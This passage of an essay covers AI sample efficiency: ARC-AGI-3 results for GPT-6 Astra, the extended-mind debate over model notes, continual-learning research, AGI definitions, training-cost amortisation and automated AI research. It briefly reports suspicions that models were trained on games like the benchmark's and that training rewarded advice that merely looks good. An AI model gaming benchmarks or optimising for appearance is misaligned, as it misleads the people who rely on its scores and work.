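The human median leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. This makes little difference on easy levels, but on the last level of bp35 the baseline comes from two of the 14 people who tried the game. Those who get that far are probably better players than average. This made models look worse compared with ordinary people in March than they were, but by September it made Astra's result more impressive, because Astra was beating the median of the successful players.

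Other features of the study probably made people look less efficient than they can be. ARC Prize paid testers for solving games, regardless of how many moves they used. Testers had only 90 minutes, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it, while a model can reason for as long as its developer will pay. The testers also had no scratch pad, whereas Astra could write notes even on the Standard harness. People with paper, unlimited time and a reward for using fewer moves might do considerably better. Nobody has published results for people under those conditions, so the 51.7 percent advantage applies only to the conditions ARC Prize used.

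Earlier practice is harder to deal with. If a developer trained a model on many similar games, the score would not count that experience. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could generate new puzzles, solve them, check its answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps for millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that something like this affected its two earlier tests, whether or not the developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' usual numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the tests nor the numbering.

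There are similar suspicions about ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was developed after the format became public, and that Anthropic hasn't explained the jump in its score. Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller improvement over the previous model, Opus 4.8, on those games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same type, but his results can't show what Anthropic used, and they concern Opus 5 rather than Astra.

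Such training would not make the result meaningless, because the hidden games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. A model that succeeds on them has learned a way of investigating new puzzles rather than a list of answers. Human testers may have acquired a similar skill from years of video games, and ARC Prize didn't try to equalise prior practice between people and models. Nobody outside the companies can judge how widely the models' skill applies. A person who quickly learns an unfamiliar card game can usually also learn their way around an unfamiliar kitchen quickly, but a model trained on puzzle grids might not be able to apply its skill to such different tasks.

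The games can also be learned from unusually few samples. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one careful experiment can settle a rule. In most jobs the result of an action varies, and a learner needs repeated trials to distinguish a real effect from chance. The games also have fixed rules and a definite win, so players know when they have finished a level, whereas a new employee may need months to find out whether a decision was good.

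ARC Prize accepts these limits, even though its president, Greg Kamradt, praised how efficiently Astra learns new games and called it "the best model we've ever tested" in a statement for OpenAI's launch (reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). The foundation defines AGI by how efficiently a system acquires skills, but it doesn't claim that Astra has reached AGI, because the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI systems can improve themselves.

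## Notes, tools and other outside memory

GPT-6 Astra's score on those games depended heavily on what its harness kept between moves. Language models that do ordinary work also depend on the software around them. A model's weights stay fixed in use, so what the model works out in one session survives only if the software saves it as notes, searchable documents or code that the model can run again. Critics say that a system like this hasn't learned anything from its work.

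Dwarkesh illustrates the complaint in a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He imagines a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt. When a student fails, the teacher sends them away and writes advice for the next student, who has to play from that advice alone. Dwarkesh argues that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the advice became.

### The complaint and the reply

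Set out in full, the complaint has three premises and two conclusions.

1. A system learns from experience only if the experience changes what that system can do later.
2. A language model's weights don't change in use, so its lessons survive only in notes, documents and code.
3. Notes, documents and code are not part of the model.
4. So the model doesn't learn from use.
5. If general intelligence requires learning from use, the model isn't generally intelligent.

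The reply starts from how people work.

1. People also depend on writing, calculators and colleagues.
2. Nobody takes this as evidence that people lack intelligence or haven't learned their jobs.
3. Unless there is a relevant difference, the same standard should apply to models.
4. So a model's dependence on outside memory doesn't show that it lacks intelligence.

If a checklist counts towards a surgeon's competence, a model's notes should count towards the model's. But years of practice have also changed the surgeon, and she would still be a surgeon without the checklist. That may be the relevant difference between her and the model. Whether it matters depends on what we count as part of the learner and on what outside aids can do for it.

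### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for drawing the boundary widely comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook, and goes too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

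Under what philosophers call the parity principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head. Clark and Chalmers give an example from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they fit.

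The argument doesn't cover every file a person could look up. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook, can easily find what he needs in it, trusts it automatically, and accepted each entry when he wrote it. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. Notes that a model wrote and its software loads at the start of every session meet these conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does. A web page the model has just found does not, because the model had never accepted its contents.

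One objection is that a notebook can be lost, whereas a person always carries their real mental abilities with them. Clark and Chalmers answer that people also temporarily lose mental abilities when they are asleep or drunk, and that the information only has to be available when the person normally needs it. This answer works even better for a model, since software can load a file of notes as reliably as it loads the weights.

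Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the whole argument rests on a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to assume that something coupled to a thing is part of it. They joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The nerve cells leading to a muscle make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. To show that a notebook belongs to a mind, Adams and Aizawa say, we would need an account of what makes a process mental.

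In their own account, mental states must involve representations that, unlike written words, don't get their meaning from social convention. The account also requires the right kind of process, and they think the evidence shows that brains handle information by different principles from notebooks and electronic devices. They admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive.

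In reply, Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. They propose that thinking spreads across a tightly coupled system only when the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind against both criticisms. The parity principle does seem to avoid the fallacy, because it depends on what job the notebook does and not merely on whether Otto is attached to it. The objection that memory and notebooks work by different processes is harder to answer. For example, people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, while a notebook preserves every line equally well.

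A language model's use of its input looks more human in this respect. Liu and colleagues found in *Lost in the Middle* (2024) that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long input. The resemblance may be superficial, but it shows that comparing processes won't always group a model's notes with Otto's.

The reply to the complaint doesn't depend on Clark and Chalmers being right, however. Otto is still an intelligent man if the notebook is outside his mind, and if it is part of his mind, he has gained a belief about where a museum is. In either case, the story doesn't show him getting better at anything, and the complaint about models is mostly about getting better.

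### What outside aids do for people

Psychologists call the use of such aids cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting the head to read a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* reports that the vast majority of people use outside aids to remember things.

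In one common type of experiment, people drag numbered circles off a screen in order, but have to remember to take a few of them to a particular edge. When the rules allow it, they can move those circles towards the correct edge at the start, as a reminder. Strategies of this kind can reduce memory errors by a factor of ten or more, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. *Get the unbalance right* notes that people tend to use such strategies more than they need to, and that they do so more if an earlier task allowed it.

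Saving information can also make it easier to learn something new. Storm and Stone asked people to study one list of words and then another. Saving the first list on a computer reduced its interference with learning the second, according to *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*. Storm and Stone's paper, *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), reports that the benefit disappeared when people couldn't rely on the saved file or when the first list was too short to cause much interference.

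*Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) is the best-known study of the drawbacks of outside memory. In one of its four experiments, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements later recalled fewer than those who believed it would erase them. In another, the computer put each statement in one of several named folders. People recalled the right folder 49 percent of the time and the statement 23 percent of the time.

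This study's reputation for failing to replicate is only partly fair, because the failed attempt in 2018 by Camerer and colleagues tested a different experiment from the same paper. That experiment tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of computers and so slow them down when they name the colours of computer-related words. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the failed attempt. The p-value was 0.26 after a first round of data collection and 0.45 after a second, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, though the effect was in the original direction. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* describes another attempt at the same experiment, with no clearer result, and adds that Camerer and colleagues had to work without materials or feedback from the original researchers.

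The claim about recall has held up somewhat better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved Information Is Remembered Less Well than Deleted Information, If the Saving Process Is Perceived as Reliable*, found the effect only when people thought the saving process was reliable. People seem to put less effort into remembering information when they trust that it will stay saved.

Trust in outside memory can be misplaced. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, experimenters secretly added items to lists that people had saved. People rarely noticed, and often came to remember the added items as part of the original list. Automatic trust was one of the conditions that made Otto's notebook count as memory, but it also makes a notebook easy to corrupt. A model that relies on its notes without checking them is vulnerable in the same way.

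### Storing, computing and getting better

These experiments are mostly about storage. An outside aid can also compute, as a calculator does, or change what the learner can do next time, as a good lesson does.

Notes are excellent for storing information, and tools are excellent for computation. A phone number written in a notebook will be unchanged in ten years, and a short program can multiply two 20-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person or language model working unaided. It would be unreasonable to penalize a person or a model for using them.

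An aid can improve a learner's performance today and leave them worse off later. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the hinting version by 127 percent. In an exam without any help, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only books and notes, while those who had used the hinting version did about as well as the books-and-notes group.

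People with amnesia show the opposite pattern, improving at a task without being able to recall anything they could write in a notebook. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and he could no longer form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see it and his hand only in a mirror, which everyone finds hard at first. His errors fell steeply across 30 attempts in three days, and he kept the improvement from one day to the next, although each day he had no memory of doing the task before. Cohen and Squire (1980), in *Preserved Learning and Retention of Pattern-Analyzing Skill in Amnesia*, found that amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words at about the normal rate and still had the skill three months later.

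A model with fixed weights and a good set of notes has almost the reverse of Molaison's condition. It can look up what happened yesterday, but yesterday's practice affects it only through the notes. Molaison could have used a notebook to make up for much of what he had lost. It is less clear what notes could give a model the kind of skill he gained by practicing mirror drawing. Dwarkesh's saxophone students have the same problem, since reading how to move their fingers doesn't train their fingers.

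Fixed weights don't necessarily prevent a system from gaining new abilities. A computer's processor never changes either, yet it can do new things whenever somebody loads new software. A fixed system that can read and follow instructions can in principle acquire any skill that instructions can express. In practice, this depends on whether somebody can write the instructions, and whether the system can find them at the right moment and follow them.

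Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) show how hard that last step can be in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They gave six language models the complete rules of two deliberately strange programming languages, with worked examples, and set them tasks that are easy in ordinary languages. One language has only eight commands. In the other, Befunge, the program runs in any direction across a grid. Given ten examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o could write a Befunge program to print a two-letter word every time, up from 72 percent with one example. But none of the models could write one to calculate a factorial. In the eight-command language, the best model, o1, succeeded at printing words about two-thirds of the time and at sorting a list of five items 1 percent of the time.

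Each model had access to the whole manual, so it had the facts it needed but lacked the fluency that a programmer gets from practice. The evidence is limited, though, because these models date from 2024 or earlier, and recent ones are much better programmers. Han and colleagues also gave no figures for people, many of whom would struggle to write a sorting program in a language with only eight symbols after reading the manual once.

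### How one AGI test scores memory

The dispute affects how close we judge current systems to be to general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence and weights each at 10 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, but both scored zero on one of the ten, storing new long-term memories.

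The memory tests take place in a new session, with outside tools switched off. A tester might show the system a phone number, a limerick or a 3,000-word story, give it 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then ask about the material. The system sees the material only once, so the tests measure sample efficiency as well as retention.

Hendrycks and colleagues call long inputs and document retrieval "capability contortions", meaning ways to use a strength to hide a weakness. They argue that rereading everything in each session takes a lot of computation, strains the model's attention, and won't work for jobs with weeks of accumulated detail. They say retrieval finds facts in a database but doesn't provide the integrated memory that a person builds from experience.

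Switching off a system's tools is a fair way to test its memory, since psychologists also take away the notebook when they test a person's, but it is a less fair way to test what the system can do at work. Han and colleagues would even build in the division that Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a defect. They propose a reasoning network that sees only a small amount of text at a time and learns to read from and write to a large external store. They argue that a model with a long input can pick up accidental patterns in it, whereas one with a short input has to learn methods that carry over to new subjects. They haven't shown that the design works at scale.

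The boundary between model and tool is also hard to draw. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT could already save facts about its users, and with that feature on it would probably have passed some of the simpler tests, such as remembering to use the Oxford comma. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might take the form of an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the weights. The 13 numbers that improved a model's mathematics take up less space than a one-line note. But an adapter, like a page of notes, is a file that software loads alongside the model, so where it is kept can't be the reason to count it as part of the model and a note as separate. A better reason would be that an adapter affects everything the model does, while a note helps only when the model reads it and knows how to apply it.

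But the test doesn't measure that difference. Its examples require the system to recall names, stories, preferences, diagrams and the steps of a procedure, all of which a good notebook could hold. None of them tests whether the system improves with practice. Molaison would have failed nearly all of them, although he could learn mirror drawing.

His case also casts doubt on whether general intelligence requires this kind of memory. He scored 112 on an IQ test after the operation, against 104 before it, and few people would say he had stopped being a general intelligence. But he relied on 27 years of learning from before the operation, much as a model relies on pretraining, and he needed care for the rest of his life. His case suggests that much of a person's intelligence can survive without new memories, although someone in that condition can do little independent work.

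The choice affects GPT-5's score less than the argument about it suggests. Full marks for memory would have raised the score from 57 to 67 percent, and leaving memory out and reweighting the other nine abilities would have given 63. Most of the marks GPT-5 missed were for other abilities, such as vision, hearing and speed. The memory score matters more as systems improve on those abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system with 90 percent overall and zero for memory would be severely limited, and they recommend reporting all ten scores instead of only the total.

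### Models that keep notes

Researchers have begun to test whether a model gets better over a series of tasks if it can take notes. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*. The model answers a question, updates a short file of strategies and code, and receives that file with the next question. It never sees the correct answers, so it has to judge for itself what to keep.

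The largest improvement came in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10 to 99 percent after it wrote a program to try the combinations, which it could then reuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled its score on the AIME mathematics contest, but improved by only 9 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Notes helped most where one reusable program could solve every problem, and much less where each question needed different knowledge.

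In one sense the model learned the Game of 24 very efficiently, since it needed to find the program only once. But the skill is in the program, so GPT-4o would score 10 percent again without the file. Similarly, owning a calculator may not make a person any better at long division.

Notes can also get worse as a model revises them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rewrote its whole file of notes after each task. After 60 tasks the file had grown to 18,282 tokens and the model's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the model had reached without notes. The paper reports better results when the model added and corrected small entries instead, with average gains over strong baselines of 10.6 percent on tasks that involve using software and 8.6 percent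 on financial tasks.

In that example, a good file improved accuracy by 3 points, but the model had to read all 18,282 tokens again for every task. A person who has absorbed a lesson doesn't have to go through it again each time they use it. Over a thousand tasks, the model would reread about 18 million tokens, though software can save some of the work by storing the results of processing the file.

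*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) compared models with eight human volunteers on a series of word games that call for strategy. The researchers gave the models their earlier experience in several forms. The models improved, but more slowly than the people and less steadily as experience accumulated. The human sample was very small, and the models are now old. Astra has since learned puzzle games in fewer moves than people, but each of those games is a single continuous task that lasts minutes or hours, so we can't infer from its scores whether it would keep improving over months in the same job.

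### From notes into weights

The alternative is to let experience change the weights. The obvious method, training the model on whatever it has just read, works surprisingly badly. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues gave a Qwen model with 7 billion weights a passage to learn, then asked it questions with the passage removed. They also had the model write its own study notes, such as implications of the passage, and trained it on those. They then used RL to reward the model for writing notes that led to better answers after training.

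| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before RL | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after RL | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone raised the score by less than one point. Rephrasing the passage and drawing conclusions from it helped a lot, as it does for students. With practice, the small model wrote notes for itself that were as useful as a much larger model's. It still got more than half of the questions wrong, and its performance on earlier passages declined as it learned new ones.

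The main obstacle to learning in the weights is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights hold everything the model knows, so changing them to add one fact can damage others. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), by Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, a model's score on a set of general questions fell by 89 percent after it learned a set of new facts by ordinary training. Training only a small adapter reduced the fall to 71 percent. The paper's new method uses a model with many separate memory slots and changes only those that the new facts activate much more than ordinary text does. With this method, the model learned the new facts just as well, and its score fell by 11 percent.

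That is a big improvement, but losing 11 percent with every new batch of facts would still be serious. People don't forget a tenth of their general knowledge when they learn something new, such as a colleague's phone number.

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) combines training with outside memory. The model generates conversations about a long document and trains on them, but the training changes a compact block of stored numbers instead of the weights. Loading this block worked as well as giving the model the whole document, and used 38.6 times less memory. Since the weights stay the same, the model loses none of what it had already learned, and a user can load a different block for each document. The block is still an outside aid, but the model doesn't have to read it word by word.

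All three methods save samples by using computation to turn a small amount of experience into a large amount of practice material. The LessWrong reply to Byrnes predicts that continual learning in areas that are hard to simulate will need both this kind of compression into weights and a world model to practise in, and will use much more computation for each real experience. The experiments so far deal mainly with facts in short passages, which a notebook already handles well, and are far from showing that a model can learn a trade on the job.

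### Learning with equal aids

The simplest version of the complaint about outside memory fails. Using notes doesn't show a lack of intelligence, since every literate person uses them. A model can also improve while its weights stay fixed, as one did when a file of its own programs took it from failing at a puzzle to solving it almost every time.

But the reply doesn't address how much experience each learner needs. Two people with identical notebooks can learn a job at very different speeds, and so can a person and a model. Otto, Inga and a model with saved notes each need to hear an address only once. To learn to judge which of a company's customers are likely to leave, a person may need a few months of cases, and nobody knows how many a note-keeping model would need. A fair test would give both the same manuals, software and place to write, then count the cases each needs to reach the same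 level. Testing both again without these aids would show how much of the improvement was in the learner and how much was in the notes.

Rereading one's own notes, like repeating a training text, adds no new samples, but reading other people's writing, which is most of what people read, can add them.

A medical student who reads that a drug causes liver damage in 1 patient in 10,000 has taken in about a dozen samples, if each word counts as one. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case herself, she would have to follow about 30,000 patients who took the drug. Other people did that work, and a count of her own lifetime experience leaves out those patients, just as it leaves out the lives of her ancestors. Models get the same benefit from the same books and are trained on far more of them, so inherited knowledge can't explain why they need more text than people do. But a skilled adult's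 abilities still depend on much more experience than one person could have in a lifetime.

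## Whether general intelligence needs human data efficiency

Models still need more text and more attempts than people for much of what they learn. The fourth premise of the argument against current methods is that a system can't be generally intelligent while that remains true. The premise can be read as three separate claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others. The first is about definitions, and holds that a system that learns inefficiently doesn't count as AGI, however much it can do. The second is about the economy, and holds that AI can't take over a large share of human work until it learns as efficiently as people do. The third is about the route to AGI, and holds that systems that learn inefficiently can't help create systems that learn like people.

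### Definitions with and without learning speed

François Chollet gave the best-known definition that includes learning speed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper behind the ARC tests. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience),

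where the difficulty of generalising is how far the task departs from what the system has practised. The system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. ARC Prize turns this measure into a threshold, and defines an AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

If that is what AGI means, the fourth premise is true by stipulation and no experiment could refute it. Nor does it help to describe pretraining as a model's prior knowledge instead of its experience, because Chollet divides by both. A system that becomes skilled by absorbing trillions of tokens gets a low score however skilled it is. (ARC-AGI-3 is more lenient, since it counts only moves in the game, and by that count GPT-6 Astra already learns faster than the median successful tester.)

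OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI by performance alone, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A collection of models trained separately for every common job would qualify, however much data the training took. Under this definition, general intelligence needs human data efficiency only if most valuable work involves learning from a few cases that no developer could have trained a model on in advance. If the definition required outperforming people at all such work, a single job of that kind would be enough, and the claim would be much easier to defend.

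Other definitions fall in between. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, judges systems by what they can do, not how they do it, but includes learning new skills among the abilities a general system should have. In Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part test, storing new memories is worth a tenth of the marks. Under these definitions, a system that learns slowly loses marks, but perhaps only a few.

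Any of these definitions is reasonable, as long as an argument doesn't switch between them. Someone who defends the premise with Chollet's definition can conclude that present systems aren't AGI in his sense. It doesn't follow that they won't automate most jobs or can't be dangerous. Much of the dispute between Byrnes and his LessWrong critic is about definitions. Byrnes said in the comments that he meant his driving example to show that nobody has yet built AGI, as he uses the term, and the critic agreed. They still disagree about how much the missing methods will differ from existing ones.

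### Spreading the cost of training

A model that learns inefficiently can still be cheap to use, because the developer pays to train it only once and can then run as many copies as customers want. Dwarkesh imagines a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, who would spend most of a lifetime reading and could then work on only one project at a time, whereas copies of a model that needed the same reading can work on millions of projects at once.

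The saving comes from amortisation, which means dividing a fixed cost among all the uses it pays for. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a company spends $50 million teaching a model one task, including the experts, the attempts and the computation. Over 100 million uses, that is 50 cents a use. Suppose also that each use costs $1 in computing and that a person would charge $20 for the same work. The model then costs $1.50 a time, and its customers have no reason to care that a person could have learned the task in a week. In general, training pays for itself when

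n > F / (w − c),

where n is the number of uses, F the cost of training, w the price of a person's work and c the cost of running the model. With these figures, the company breaks even after about 2.6 million uses. The table keeps the same prices and varies the number of uses.

| Uses before the task changes | Share of the $50 million per use | Most the company could spend on training and break even |
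|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $0.50 | $1.9 billion |
| 1 million | $50 | $19 million |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $190,000 |
| 100 | $500,000 | $1,900 |

Sample efficiency affects F, the cost of training. If that cost is proportional to the number of samples, a method that needed 263 times fewer samples would reduce it from $50 million to $190,000, and a task with 10,000 uses would become worth training for. Sample efficiency therefore determines how small a task can be and still repay the cost of automating it. It matters little for the largest tasks, where developers could waste far more than they do now and still make a profit.

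There is little published evidence about the real value of F. Dwarkesh says that the companies supplying expert examples and practice tasks earn billions of dollars a year, and he expects this to grow to tens of billions. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Tom Reed, 2026) cites Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring). According to Mechanize, each environment takes one engineer about a week and fixes a single failure observed in a leading model.

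Assuming an engineer's week costs $10,000, one repair pays for itself after about 530 uses at the prices above, and 5,000 repairs would cost $50 million. The estimate leaves out the cost of computation, and Mechanize has an interest in persuading people that models need these environments because it sells them. Even so, common office tasks come up often enough to cover costs of this size many times over. Dwarkesh accepts this and cites AI companies' revenue as evidence. In his August 2026 post *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he adds that their revenue is growing far faster than their computing power, which he takes as a sign that they are spreading training costs over more users.

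### Work that developers can't train for in advance

Training does not pay for itself on tasks with few uses. Some tasks are rare, such as a product recall that a company handles once a decade. Others change too soon or exist in only one firm, such as a purchasing procedure that thirty employees use and their manager rewrites every spring.

A model can often read and follow such a procedure, as it can other notes. Dwarkesh uses the example of saxophone students to illustrate the parts of a job that notes don't convey. He expects the solution for those parts to be models whose weights keep changing as they work.

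That solution can make the model expensive to run, because a chip runs a large model efficiently only when it processes many requests at once with the same weights. For DeepSeek V3, Dwarkesh estimates that the most efficient number is more than 2,400. A big company with its own version of the weights might generate that many requests, but an individual with a personal version could pay over a hundred times as much for each answer. So the running cost c, like the training cost F, is higher when fewer people share what the model has learned. Small adapters would mostly solve this problem if they could store the lessons, because many users could then share the main weights. But nobody has shown that an adapter can hold everything a person learns in a year at a job.

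According to the LessWrong reply to Byrnes, if models stayed a hundred times less sample-efficient than people, the work left for people would be work that meets two conditions. First, automating it, including collecting data and training and running the model, must cost more than the wages saved. Second, it must require adapting to new situations faster than a model can, whether developers train the model for them or it learns about them from its input. The purchasing procedure meets the first condition, because a special training run would cost more than thirty people's time. It probably fails the second, because a good model can read the new rules. Work that depends on an experienced negotiator's feel for one difficult supplier might meet both.

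Many copies working at the same time can also make up for slow learning. Suppose a person takes six months to become good at a job, and a model needs a hundred times as much experience, or 50 years. If 10,000 copies do the job and pool what they learn, they collect 50 years of experience in less than two days. Dwarkesh expects this pooling to give the company with the most users a growing advantage. He acknowledges that merging many separately updated sets of weights into one model may be difficult.

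Pooling experience across copies of a model works only if the copies do similar work and their customers allow the developer to learn from it. It also can't shorten the wait for results. If a company finds out after six months whether a hiring decision was good, 10,000 copies making such decisions will get many results at once, but only after six months. Those results are useful for learning which candidates do well, but if the copies then change their approach, they must wait another six months to see whether it worked. A person who needs only a few rounds of trial and error has an advantage here that adding copies can't remove.

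Reed thinks the discussion of efficiency overlooks a more basic problem, the lack of relevant data. For most jobs, he argues, existing text describes the work and gives advice about it but doesn't record anyone doing it. A model can write convincing strategy advice for the card game *Dominion* and still play it badly, because its training rewarded advice that looks good. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the exception, because the text on GitHub is the work itself. For the rest, he says, even a thousandfold gain in efficiency wouldn't help, because there is no relevant data to learn from.

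Reed is right about a system that never leaves the data centre. But a new employee also starts with no data about the job and collects it by working, and a system that learned as efficiently as a person could do the same once a customer put it to work. Data efficiency is most valuable when every sample has to come from real customers, at the speed of real events, because samples are then hard to get. So Reed's argument implies that data efficiency is more important for these jobs, not less. It also gives developers a reason to put inefficient models to work early, since that is the only way to collect the missing data.

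Robotics combines all of these difficulties. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how many hours of demonstrations would be enough, not the price of recording them. At an assumed $30 an hour, 5 million hours would cost $150 million, or $150 per robot if the developer could sell a million. Five billion hours would cost $150 billion, and a hundredfold gain in efficiency would then determine whether anyone could afford the project.

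In these cases, human-level efficiency seems necessary for some work and unnecessary for much of the rest. Dwarkesh says the share of the economy in each group is a question about jobs more than about AI. No one has measured that share, and counting whole jobs would give a poor estimate because most jobs mix routine tasks with unfamiliar ones. An accountant may spend most of the week on tasks that any AI developer could train a model to do, but be paid mainly for the few hours of work that are different each time.

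### Getting inefficient systems to do the research

Some jobs are hard to train AI systems for in advance. To automate them, developers plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers find a way for AI systems to learn from less data. AI research suits existing training methods because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments, and a computer can check many of the results. Developers would also use the automated researchers themselves, and have enough work for them to repay almost any training cost. If the plan succeeds, AI systems will discover how to learn as efficiently as people, without having needed that efficiency beforehand.

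Some of the people carrying out the plan think it is close to working. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that he had reluctantly come to believe AI would take over AI research from end to end. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own work, describes a progression from people writing all the code, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing and editing whole files. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted.

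OpenAI and Anthropic both made stronger claims in September 2026. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and choose what to study. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Each company measured its own systems, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

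An outside test had less favourable results. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and both companies have released stronger models since July. But the failure matters for the plan because the agents were bad at judging which ideas are worth pursuing and whether a result is convincing, and finding a new way to learn requires both.

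METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and published its findings in November. *Iron Makes Iron* quotes its main conclusion that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics objected that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version. Others said that the company's spending on computing had grown even faster than its models' abilities, which could explain the improvement without any contribution from AI researchers. These doubts come partly from competitors, since the author of *Iron Makes Iron* works at OpenAI and two of the critics it names work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they are reasonable given how much data is missing from the public report.

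In June, Dwarkesh left open whether the plan could work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks this would speed up progress so much that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

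In a discussion eleven days later, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeated his complaint that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He also called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He now holds that the gap is real but that inefficient systems will overcome it anyway. His forecast moved by years in about three months, so another few months of evidence could presumably move it again.

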